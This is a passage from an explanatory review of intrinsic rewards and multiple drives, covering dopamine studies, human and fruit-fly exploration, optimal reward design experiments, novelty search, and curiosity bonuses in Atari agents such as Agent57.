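Dopamine is the best-known candidate for a single training signal in the brain. In the classic account, dopamine neurons all broadcast the same reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets or now expects and the reward it expected a moment before. Recordings show more variety. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) describes dopamine neurons that respond to particular visual features, and relates them to a model in which each neuron calculates its error from only some features of the situation.

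Two neurons might predict the same total reward from different features, such as what the animal sees and where it is, so signals that differ by feature are not evidence of several objectives. Differences by type of reward are more relevant. *Reward Bases* (2024) reports that some dopamine neurons mainly carry the prediction error for one type of reward, and cites an earlier study in which separate groups of neurons responded to food and to water delivered into the stomach. It proposes that the brain learns about each type separately, which lets an animal change its behaviour at once when it stops being hungry and becomes thirsty. The field robot that recorded samples and charge separately had the same advantage.

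*Correctness is its own reward* (2025) lists several other possible explanations, including that different neurons track different parts of the range of possible rewards, from pessimistic to optimistic. In *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond* (2024), Gershman, Assad and colleagues think that the original theory is probably too simple but that a more general version can survive. For now, the dopamine evidence gives some support to the idea that animals learn about food and water separately, but much less to the claim that they have no overall objective.

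### What people do when nobody sets a goal

Most of these experiments offer a few options with known rewards, which is far from an open environment. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play the survival game Crafter for up to 20 minutes. None had seen the game before, and they got no goal or score. The adults still took over 2,700 actions on average, and the children over 1,300. The researchers measured progress mainly by how many of the game's achievements, such as making a wooden pickaxe, each player reached.

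They then calculated how much each player's behaviour increased three quantities that researchers use as intrinsic rewards. Entropy, the closest of the three to novelty, measures the variety of situations a player has been in. Information gain is highest for actions the player has rarely tried in the current situation. By their formula, a first attempt adds 0.69 and a tenth adds about 0.10. Empowerment measures control. It is 2 bits if four actions lead to four different and predictable results, and zero if they all lead to the same result.

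| Quantity | Went with more achievements in | Change over the session |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Adults and children | Rose quickly, then levelled off |
| Information gain | Adults only | Fell from one game to the next |
| Empowerment | Adults and children | Rose steadily |

Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may guide people early, while there is plenty left to see, and that control becomes a better guide later. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but the study did not test which quantity drove success at each stage. The result for information gain also differs between versions of the study. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, a 2023 workshop abstract, reported that entropy, empowerment and information gain were all associated with human exploration, while a 2025 preprint found this only for entropy and empowerment.

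The measurements are also partly circular. The researchers defined a player's situation partly by what the player was carrying, and many achievements consist of getting a new item. A player who makes more tools will therefore tend to have higher entropy, whatever the motive. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who more often voiced a goal, such as needing meat, reached many more achievements (a correlation of 0.80). Self-set goals may therefore matter too, though the sample is tiny.

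For comparison, the team trained artificial agents from scratch for a million steps. Agents rewarded for information gain did about as well as the children on everything except how much of the map they covered. The adults beat both these agents and agents rewarded for entropy on every measure. But the adults already knew that trees give wood and that axes cut, so their higher scores may not reflect better motives. No agent was rewarded for empowerment, which takes a lot of computation to measure, so the study doesn't show whether adding that reward would have closed the gap.

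Control does seem to matter in at least one other game. Lidayan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Brändle and colleagues in which adults combined elements to create new ones. Players favoured elements that allowed more combinations later, as they would if they were trying to increase their empowerment.

Other experiments have found that people seek novelty, surprise or information. Gruaz and colleagues suggest that these findings differ because the best thing to be curious about depends on the surroundings. They simulated agents with six intrinsic rewards in many small artificial worlds. Information gain was usually best for discovering every location and for learning how the world worked, and novelty was best for visiting all locations evenly. Agents that sought both came close to the best result in every type of world, and were also very good at collecting external rewards. An animal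 that doesn't know what kind of world it will be born into might therefore benefit from having both motives.

### Fruit flies and twenty intrinsic goals

In fruit flies, researchers can compare candidate motives with brain activity as well as behaviour. Kutscher and colleagues used recordings of nine flies that walked on a floating ball in the dark with their heads held still. Activity in one small brain region 15 to 8 seconds before a turn predicted the turn's direction with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The fly's movements in the same period predicted it with 60.5% accuracy.

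The team then trained agents in a simulated fly body, each with one of 20 intrinsic rewards and no external reward. Ten times a second, each agent picked one of seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. When tested on a virtual ball, agents trained with nine of the 20 rewards never turned or turned in only one direction.

The best match came from a method called DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". It gives the agent a randomly chosen label $z$, called a skill, and rewards each step by

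$$r_t = \log q(z \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)$$

Here $q$ is a learned guess at which skill the agent is using, based on what it senses, and $\pi$ is the probability of the action it chose. The first term rewards skills that lead to recognisably different situations, and the second rewards varied actions within each skill.

The DIAYN agent's internal activity predicted its turns with 82.1% accuracy, and its movements predicted them with 74.7%. Both figures are well above the flies', but their ratio, 1.10, is the same. A rival method came closer to the flies' accuracy, with 65.4% from internal activity and 66.3% from movements, but its internal activity predicted turns no better than its movements did. DIAYN's skills also differed in how strongly they favoured left or right, much as individual flies do. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may follow one fairly fixed strategy,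 with strategies varying across the population.

One formula reproduced several features of the flies' spontaneous behaviour. But the flies had no food, predators or mates, so the experiment left out the needs that usually compete with exploration. Each agent also had only one of the 20 rewards, so the results don't show whether a combination would have matched the flies better.

### From animals to machines

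Even if brains keep several drives separate at every stage, from sensing a need to choosing an action, engineers would still need a reason to copy them, because evolution worked under constraints that many machines don't share.

Reproduction would be a very poor training signal for an animal because it happens late and rarely, and an animal that dies young never receives the signal. Hunger and pain give feedback within minutes or hours, while the animal can still act on it. Engineers also struggle with rare rewards, but they can run a robot through millions of simulated lifetimes and copy what it learns into every machine they build.

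An animal also has a small brain and only one body, which can starve, freeze or be eaten. Drives with built-in priorities may save it from working out the distant consequences of every action. An agent with more computing power could do more of that planning itself, as the far-sighted robot did when it recharged only to collect more samples.

Biology also lacks a comparison group, because every animal that psychologists study has something like hunger. Nobody can check how a similar animal with a single built-in goal would have fared. Selection favours the best of the inherited variants that arise, so such an animal may be missing because the design never arose, rather than because it did worse. The number of signals in a body doesn't show how many objectives it has, either. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the body tracks salt alone through taste receptors, signals from the gut and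 sensors in the blood, but several signals can inform one estimate of one need.

Animals show that agents with several drives can manage in open environments, and they suggest some drives worth trying in machines. The more a machine's situation resembles an animal's, the more the example applies. A field robot that can strand itself with a flat battery is much like a hungry animal, while a program that edits files on a server has little in common with one.

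## Why might an agent do better by pursuing something other than its goal?

Hunger and pain help an animal because reproduction comes too late and too rarely to learn from. The search by Singh and colleagues for the reward that scores best on a fixed yardstick applies the same idea to machines. For a learner $A$, a range of environments $E$ and a yardstick $F$, the optimal reward is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\;\big|\;A \text{ learns from } r \text{ in } E\big]$$

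where $h$ is the history of one lifetime in an environment drawn at random from $E$. If the yardstick itself is among the candidate rewards, the optimal reward can't do worse than it. The interesting question is when it does better.

### Limits on foresight, memory and knowledge

An unlimited agent gains nothing from pursuing a reward other than the measure it is judged by. If that measure is its reward, it finds the behaviour with the highest possible expected score, so any other reward could only keep the expected score the same or lower it.

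Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied the effects of an agent's limits in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. A simulated bird hunts for a worm in three short dead-end corridors. Each time the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird is scored by how many worms it eats. It may need to plan up to eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. If it plans only three steps ahead and is rewarded only for eating, it sees no difference between its options when the worm is further away, so it moves at random.

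Sorg and colleagues added a second reward for actions the bird had not taken recently from its current square, and tuned the balance between the two rewards separately for each planning depth. The extra reward made no difference to a bird that didn't plan, or to one that planned eight or more steps ahead. At depths in between it helped a great deal, and at some of them it helped as much as planning at least two more steps ahead.

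The same reward can partly make up for a poor memory. In another version, the bird can see the worm only when it is on the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has already checked. Its model of the world keeps predicting worms where it found them before. Singh and colleagues report that a bird with a reward only for eating got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward, the bird ate 409. That reward put a weight of 0.989 on neglected actions and only 0.147 on eating, even though the bird was judged only by how many worms it ate. Sorg and colleagues found that, over longer runs, the bird with this reward ate about 65% as many worms as an agent that kept track of where it had looked, so adding a memory works better when designers can do it.

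A third limit is a faulty model of the world. Sorg and colleagues built a room with two dark squares in the middle that the bird couldn't tell apart. When rewarded only for worms, the bird kept walking in and out on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. In a second room, a fan blew the bird back from the shortest route, and its model didn't account for the fan. The best rewards combined a reward for food, a strong penalty for places where the bird's predictions had been wrong, and a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried.

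| Reward | Worms per 1,000 steps, dark room | Worms per 1,000 steps, windy room |
|---|---|---|
| Worms only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Combination tuned in the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Combination tuned in the windy room | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Near-optimal agent, for reference | 90.3 | 82.6 |

Each combination tuned in one room worked almost as well in the other. This is encouraging for open environments, where designers can't tune a reward for every situation. But the two rooms were similar, and in both, caution only made the bird take a short detour. Caution would have hurt the bird far more if the worms had been in the dark.

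Sorg and colleagues designed these rooms to expose particular weaknesses, so they also tried a standard problem in which the agent swings up a two-jointed arm. They judged the agent by how long it took, but it learned faster when its reward also depended on the height of the arm's tip. The added reward helped at every level of detail in the agent's value estimates except the coarsest.

### The hungry-thirsty experiment

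Every learner also has limited time. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave an agent 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point for each step on which it isn't hungry, and eating prevents hunger for one step. Drinking earns no points, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. The food and water locations vary between lifetimes, so each agent has to learn them.

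The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the difference between the two numbers in the top row matters most. That difference acts as a penalty of 0.04 for each thirsty step, although thirst isn't part of the measure used to judge the agent.

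Many rewards outscored the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of them penalised thirst. The differences were very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 10^{-5}$). Scores were highest with a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties beat the hunger-only reward. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but the agent then spent too little time eating.

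The thirst penalty probably helps because it gives the agent useful feedback from its first drink. If it were rewarded only for meals, the agent would get no encouragement until it had drunk, walked to the food and eaten before its thirst returned. If the walk takes ten steps, the chance of arriving without thirst is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and it is lower for a beginner, which won't walk straight there. With enough time the agent would learn to drink without the penalty, as the far-sighted field robot learned to recharge without a reward for charge.

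An agent that received a positive reward for a meal and zero for everything else did very badly, and adding a small penalty for hunger improved its performance. Singh and colleagues think this is because the agent starts out valuing every action at about zero. The penalty makes the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores more. A comparison with the plain reward would have overstated the benefit of the thirst penalty by including part of this effect.

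How much a better reward helps seems to depend on the world. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), Niekum, Barto and Spector later evolved rewards for the same grid world. William Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, describes the improvement in a note as slight when the world stayed the same, and larger when it changed or the agents had short lives.

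Singh and colleagues also tested agents in a changing world. Each agent had to open boxes to catch the food inside, but the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best reward penalised hunger slightly less when the agent opened a box. Agents with this reward practised opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps, then began eating as soon as food appeared. Agents with a reward based only on hunger still had to learn that boxes were worth opening.

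A designer can therefore want to maximize one number and still give the agent several drives. In these experiments, thirst, curiosity and caution are all means to a simple end. The results are a reason to build drives into a limited agent, but they don't show that the designer should have more than one final goal. They also don't show that each drive needs its own learner, since the agents learned from a single combined reward.

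### When the goal points the wrong way

Some goals mislead a search even when there is plenty of time. In a maze, a dead end may lie close to the exit, so a robot that stops there looks more successful than one on the long route out. Researchers call such a goal deceptive. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper, adds that ordinary objectives don't reward the stepping stones towards a solution.

In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested an alternative called novelty search. They evolved small neural networks to steer a robot through a maze. One version of the search favoured networks whose robots finished close to the exit. Novelty search ignored the exit and favoured networks whose robots finished far from where previous robots had ended up. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, while the version that favoured closeness to the exit found one in only 3.

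Novelty search works here partly because a walled maze has a limited number of places to end up. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside, and novelty search rarely solved the maze. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011), Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez tested a task with far more possible behaviours and found that selecting for novelty alone was no better than selecting for success. Novelty did help keep a success-based search diverse. An open environment is more like the maze without its wall, so it favours selecting for both novelty and success.

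These experiments are only indirect evidence for drives inside an agent. The individual robots had no curiosity and followed whatever rule their network encoded. The search process used novelty to choose which networks to copy.

### Drives that evolve or learn

Researchers have also let internal rewards evolve instead of specifying them in advance. In a simulated world that David Ackley and Michael Littman described in 1991, each creature inherited one network that evaluated its situation and another that chose its actions. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life and trained the action network. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longer than those that only evolved or only learned. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) reports that positive rewards for food evolved in simulated agents that also inherit their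 rewards.

Evolutionary search can also find better rewards than those on a designer's list. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) evolved small programs that calculated the reward in the hungry-thirsty world. These programs outscored the best of the 3,240 rewards, even when hunger and thirst were their only inputs, because they weren't restricted to a fixed set of values. Adding irrelevant random inputs slowed the search only a little.

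The method has worked in a much richer game. In 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of agents to play capture the flag in a three-dimensional video game. Each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. An outer process evaluated the agents by whether they won, and gave weaker agents mutated copies of stronger agents' settings. The trained agents won more often than strong human players. The outer process tuned learning rates as well as rewards, so the result reflects both.

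In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zeyu Zheng and colleagues trained a network to produce rewards based on everything an agent had experienced in its life so far. They trained it over many lifetimes to increase the agents' total score on the task. In one world, two objects periodically swapped values, and the network learned to push the agent to explore again shortly before each swap.

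A physical robot can adjust the weights of its drives while it works. *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose* (Romero, Bellas and Duro, 2021) gave a two-armed Baxter robot drives to assemble parts, to win a human supervisor's approval, and for energy, which it measured with a light sensor. The weights all started at 0.5. Every 500 steps, an evolutionary strategy could try new weights, and it kept them if they satisfied the drives better overall. Halfway through the 20,000 steps, the task changed from assembling parts to assembling them and showing them to the supervisor, and the robot adapted its weights. The order of the weights mattered more than their exact sizes. However, the comparison was with a robot whose weights stayed equal, which is a weaker baseline than well-chosen fixed weights. The weights were also scored by how well they satisfied the drives, so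 a badly chosen drive would have distorted the score.

All these systems adjust rewards with an outer measure. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent choose its own goals by how much better it expects to do than its current estimates suggest. For a goal $g$ in situation $s$, the attraction is

$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

where $V$ is the value the agent would actually obtain by pursuing the goal and $\hat V$ is its present estimate. Suppose the field robot can reach its base, with a value of 0.9 that it already estimates correctly. It could also reach a nearby ridge, with a value of 0.5 that it estimates at 0.1. The base has an attraction of 0 and the ridge 0.4, so the robot heads for the ridge. Once it knows the way, that attraction also drops to zero and the robot moves on. If it chose by value alone, it would keep going back to the base.

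The robot must predict which estimates are too low before it has corrected them, which may be the hard part. Gershman draws support mainly from psychology, such as people's preference for payments that rise over time. The proposal combines features of one objective and many, because a single rule generates an endless series of goals. Gershman acknowledges that the arrangement is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary problem with one reward and a larger description of the situation. The practical advantage is that the agent has a smaller problem to solve once it has picked a goal.

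### The cost of finding good drives

The hungry-thirsty experiment doesn't count the experience used to find the best reward. Each agent lives for 75,000 steps, so trying 3,240 rewards for even one lifetime each takes 243 million steps. The winning reward is chosen using results from all those lives, information that an agent given only the goal doesn't have. The comparison between the two designs is therefore unfair if both should have equal experience.

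*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) accounted for the computing time needed to find a better reward by giving two agents the same total time per decision. One agent spent all of it planning towards the goal it was judged on. The other spent part of it learning a better reward and the rest planning with that reward. The second agent did better in several small worlds and in the board game Othello. Designers can also spread the computing needed for the search over many agents that use the same reward, much as evolution does.

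Another danger is that a reward may suit only one kind of learner. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested thousands of rewards in a version of the hungry-thirsty world. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the learning algorithm, the new ranking of the rewards was largely uncorrelated with the old one. The rewards that Zheng and colleagues learned did carry over to other kinds of learner, but designers can't assume that theirs will.

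Human designers also write poor rewards. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in this world. 68% wrote rewards that worked well only with their own choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote rewards whose best policy wasn't the intended one. Many had judged how good each situation was by itself, but the agent maximises its total reward over time. For example, if the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for having just eaten, the agent can do no better than stand at the water and drink.

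There is a way to add hints without changing the best policy. The designer assigns each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over an endless run with bounded potentials, the additions cancel:

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

This total depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't favour one policy over another. This property also limits how useful the hints are. Singh and colleagues point out that the influence of such hints fades as the agent learns, but the forgetful bird needed a reason to explore for its whole life. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an outer process to adjust the weight of each hint according to the original reward. If a hint misleads the agent, the process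 can reduce its weight to zero.

### Do drives matter less as agents improve?

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that internal rewards help less as agents become less limited. The extra reward stopped helping their bird once it could plan eight steps ahead, which fits this pattern. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument about evolution from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that a creature that fully understood the world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants, but one without that understanding benefits from valuing intermediate steps such as eating.

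An agent's limits depend on its surroundings as well as its abilities. Looking eight steps ahead is enough in three short corridors but not for planning a month in the desert. An agent in an open environment will always have some limits, so drives may be more than the temporary aid this argument implies. Even as learning and planning improve, some internal rewards may always help, though probably not the same ones.

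A drive that helps a weak agent can hold back a stronger one. The forgetful bird needed a reward for neglected actions almost seven times as large as its reward for eating. If designers gave it a good memory and kept those rewards the same, the bird could work out where the worm might be and still have a strong incentive to go elsewhere. Designers who improve an agent's abilities therefore need to retune its drives.

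## Does adding curiosity to a task reward make agents more capable?

The usual way to make an agent curious is to calculate an intrinsic reward at every step and add it to the reward for the task:

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + \beta\, r^{\text{curiosity}}_t$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts in the agent's reward. Experimenters then judge the agent by the task alone, so curiosity is useful only if it helps the agent get more task reward.

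An agent without a curiosity reward usually explores by chance. In the standard method, ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time and otherwise does what currently looks best. This works well if rewards are common. If the first reward requires ten correct choices in a row, each from four options, an agent acting at random finds it about once in a million attempts.

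### Five curiosity rewards

| Reward | Formula | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$ | In a rich world nearly every situation is new, so the counts stay near zero |
| Prediction error | $\lVert \hat{x}_{t+1} - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$ | Random noise never becomes predictable, so it stays rewarding forever |
| Learning progress | $e_n - e_{n+1}$ | It can fade before the agent has explored enough |
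| Information gain | $\sum_w p'(w)\log_2 \frac{p'(w)}{p(w)}$ | Practical estimates often mistake noise for something learnable |
| Empowerment | $\max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$ | The agent may settle where it has control and stop exploring |

The visit count $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in situation $s$. The bonus shrinks with the square root of this count because uncertainty about an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. A situation the agent has been in 100 times therefore earns a tenth of the bonus of one it has been in once.

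Exact counts are of little use in a video game, where the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. A model that estimates how common each screen is gives the current screen a probability $\rho$, and then, after training on that screen once more, a higher probability $\rho'$. If the model were simply counting, these would be $\hat N/\hat n$ and $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$, where $\hat N$ is the number of times it had seen the screen and $\hat n$ the total number of screens. Solving for the count gives

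$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If the model's probability for a screen rises from 1% to about 1.49%, the pseudo-count is 2, as though the agent had seen that screen twice in 200 screens. Because the model generalises, a new screen that resembles earlier ones also gets a count above zero.

A curiosity bonus can be based on prediction error. The agent predicts its next observation, and the bonus is the squared distance between the prediction $\hat x_{t+1}$ and the observation $x_{t+1}$. In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), Stadie, Levine and Abbeel tested this on 14 Atari games, and their agents learned faster than ones that explored at random. In one game, the predictor modelled resurfacing poorly, so resurfacing earned a large bonus and the agent learned to do it at the right time. But when the scenery changed sharply,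 the predictor could not adapt quickly enough, and almost every situation earned the same bonus, so the bonus no longer guided exploration.

The best-known problem with rewarding prediction error is the noisy television. Suppose a robot is in a room with a screen full of static, where each pixel is 0 or 1 at random. The robot's best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however long it watches. The robot soon learns that the room's door always opens when pushed, and its prediction error for the door falls to zero. It therefore earns more reward by watching the static than by going through the door.

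*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) describes two designs that partly avoid the trap. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicts only the features of a scene that help the agent work out which action it just took, so static that the agent can't influence should be left out. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the output of another whose weights are random and never change. That output depends only on the current screen, so the agent doesn't have to predict what happens next. The copying error is low for screens like those the agent has already seen.

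Learning progress rewards the agent when its error falls from $e_n$ to $e_{n+1}$. The static earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 because the error stays the same. Information gain applies the same idea to beliefs. It rewards the agent when an observation changes the probability it gives to a possible world $w$ from $p(w)$ to $p'(w)$. If an agent thinks its charger is equally likely to be in any of four places and then learns which one, it gains 2 bits.

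Both rewards can fade too quickly. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for the models they consider, the information gain from an observation is at most $1/\hat N$. After 100 visits, it is at most 0.01, while the count bonus is still 0.1. Kolter and Ng had already proved that a bonus shrinking as fast as $1/N$ cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent may stop exploring too soon.

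Empowerment, the measure of control from the Crafter study, is the most information that the agent's action $A$ can give about the next situation $S'$. Belikov warns that an agent with this reward could get stuck flipping a switch with many settings, and doubts that any change to the agent would fix this. Belikov proposes adding energy limits to the environment instead. If low energy made the agent's movements unreliable, the agent would have less control, so it would need to recharge to stay empowered. A single reward would then produce what looks like a drive to recharge, but Belikov has not yet tested this.

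### Bonuses in Atari games

Results on the game *Montezuma's Revenge* support adding curiosity to a task reward. The player explores rooms full of traps, and points are so rare that most agents before 2016 scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues gave a standard agent a curiosity reward called a pseudo-count bonus. Within 50 million frames, it could reliably pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and their best run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames. They also tested the bonus with a second learning algorithm on 60 games. The bonus reduced the number of games on which that algorithm failed to score at least 50% better than random play from 15 to 10.

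Later papers reported higher scores, but they used different learning algorithms and trained for different lengths of time. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested every bonus with the same strong learning algorithm, Rainbow, for 200 million frames. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, ε-greedy exploration still did badly, while the alternatives consistently reached 2,500 points. The pseudo-count from 2016 did as well as the newer bonuses, reaching 5,000 points.

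On five of the six hard games, however, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy exploration, and on *Gravitar* ε-greedy did much better. The pseudo-count bonus made the agent worse on all but one of the games where exploration is easy, and the two prediction-error bonuses only matched ε-greedy there. Researchers had classed the six games as hard because an older, weaker agent failed at them, and a better learning algorithm had since removed much of the difficulty. This fits Sorg and colleagues' conjecture that internal rewards help less as agents become less limited.

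The benchmark results may somewhat understate how well the bonuses can work, because Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned them only on *Montezuma's Revenge* and left out other techniques that had been critical to RND's original results. But an agent in an open environment can't have its curiosity retuned for every new task, so poor transfer between games is still a weakness.

### Agent57

Some games need far more exploration than others, so *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) adjusts the amount of curiosity to the game. The agent learns 32 policies, each with its own curiosity weight $\beta_j$ and discount factor $\gamma_j$. The discount factor ranges from 0.99 for the most curious policy, a horizon of roughly 100 steps, to 0.9999 for the least curious, a horizon of roughly 10,000.

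Before each game, a simple algorithm picks which of the 32 policies to play. It usually picks one that has recently scored well, and sometimes picks one at random. Only the game score counts, so a curious policy is played more often only if it leads to points.

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games. Comparing it with related agents shows how much of that result came from curiosity. The others all build on R2D2, which here uses the same learning rule as Agent57. Never Give Up is an earlier agent that divides its experience evenly among its more and less curious policies. In the last column, 100% is the human benchmark and 0% is random play.

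| Agent | Curiosity | Picks its settings adaptively | Games above human benchmark | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | No | No | 52 | 1,458% |
| Never Give Up | Yes | No | 51 | 1,360% |
| R2D2 with adaptive choice | No | Discount factor only | 54 | 2,358% |
| Agent57 | Yes | Yes | 57 | 1,933% |

Curiosity without the adaptive choice did slightly worse than no curiosity. With the adaptive choice, curiosity raised the total from 54 games to 57 but lowered the median score. Agent57 differs from the third agent in other ways, such as using separate networks for the two rewards, so curiosity may not account for all three extra games. Agent57's advantage was in the few games where other agents learn almost nothing.

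R2D2 can beat the human benchmark on *Skiing*, one of the hardest games, without curiosity if its discount factor is 0.9999. The player learns the time penalty for each missed gate only at the end of the game. The same setting makes R2D2 unstable on other games. Agent57 took 78 billion frames to pass the benchmark on *Skiing*, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second, so its record provides little evidence about how fast curiosity helps an agent learn.

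Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also built a small test where curiosity and the task conflict. An agent and a coin start at random places in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Touching the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode. The agent earns the most task reward by going straight to the coin, and the most curiosity reward by avoiding it and visiting every other square. When one network learned policies both with and without curiosity, even the policy without it got worse at reaching the coin as the curiosity rewards for the other policies grew. Using separate networks for the task reward and the curiosity reward made the agent much more robust, although the two designs have the same objective in theory.

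The real game *Surround* has a similar conflict, since trapping the opponent earns a reward but ends the round. Never Give Up scored about as well as random play, but with separate networks it came close to the best possible score. Some of the harm from adding curiosity therefore comes from how the agent learns its value estimates, and better engineering can remove that part.

### When curiosity picks the less informative option

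An agent can also maximise a curiosity reward perfectly and still fail to find out what matters. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows this with a machine that has an alarm and a display. The alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent makes an irreversible choice between inspecting the machine and playing with the display. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. If the agent chooses the display, it responds to button presses with digits and random colours. The agent can hear the alarm in both cases, and it already knows the rule that governs the display.

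Inspecting is the better way to explore, because the agent can then use the known rule to generate everything the display might have shown. An agent that plays instead can never fully recover what it missed, since the alarm could still ring after any period of silence. If it must say whether the alarm will ever ring, it does no better than a coin flip in the worst case.

Even so, three of the standard rewards favour the display:

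- The count bonus favours it because the display keeps producing several different observations, while a machine with its display off produces mostly zeros. The bonus picks the display whenever the agent adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more.
- A reward for surprising observations favours it because the random colours stay surprising, although there is nothing to learn from them.
- Empowerment favours it because the buttons control the digit, which is worth one bit each time the display is active and nothing when it is off.

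This trap is more general than the noisy television because the display is partly controllable, so it would still attract an agent that ignores everything outside its control.

An agent rewarded for information gain chooses inspection if it discounts the future at all, and has no preference if it doesn't. In the example, there is a one-half probability that the alarm never rings, and each further step of delay is half as likely as the one before, so the total uncertainty is 2 bits. Inspection removes one of those bits at once. An agent that only listens also becomes surer over time. After ten silent alarm signals, the chance of a later alarm is 1 in 1,025. In the limit, it gains the same 2 bits, but more slowly.

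The formula used for the curiosity reward also matters. Suppose an agent can learn either four unknown yes-or-no facts at once or only three of them, one at a time. Information gain rewards the first option with 4 bits and the second with 3. Another published reward adds up the absolute changes in the agent's beliefs. Under that reward, learning all four facts at once scores 1.875, because the probability of the true combination of answers rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen fall to zero. Learning three facts separately scores 1 per fact, or 3 in total, so the agent prefers the option that teaches it less.

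Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always favours strictly better exploration if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. This is a good theoretical reason to prefer it to the other rewards, though real agents can only estimate it. Their examples also contain no task, and if a designer needed an agent that was good with displays, the "worse" choice might be the useful one.

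### Combining curiosity with control

Because curiosity and empowerment fail in different ways, an agent might do better with both. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested this in a small grid world with deadly lava and slippery ice, on which the agent can't control where it ends up. The agent got no task reward. It learned for 10,000 steps from novelty, information gain, empowerment, or a combination of the last two.

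The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it kept returning to the ice to learn its dynamics and often slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed in its starting position and never died. The agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the world and began to avoid the ice once it recognised that it couldn't control what happened there. It made more discoveries per death than agents with either reward alone.

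In a second experiment, Mantiuk and colleagues used Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of the world from images. They trained it on intrinsic rewards alone in four types of environment, then tested it in new environments using only a task reward. Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable environments, and empowerment worked best in random ones. Adding or multiplying information gain and empowerment generally worked at least as well as the best single reward, but the advantage was smaller than for the simple agent.

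These runs also show how the traps arise in practice. In a harmless world with randomly moving walls, the agent rewarded for information gain saw many different things but rarely reached the goal, because it fixated on the walls. Information gain should in theory ignore noise, but Mantiuk and colleagues found that their estimate of it often confused what the agent had yet to learn with what nobody could predict. With the novelty reward, the agent's internal description of a place kept changing as it learned, so familiar places still looked new and the agent had little reason to go elsewhere.

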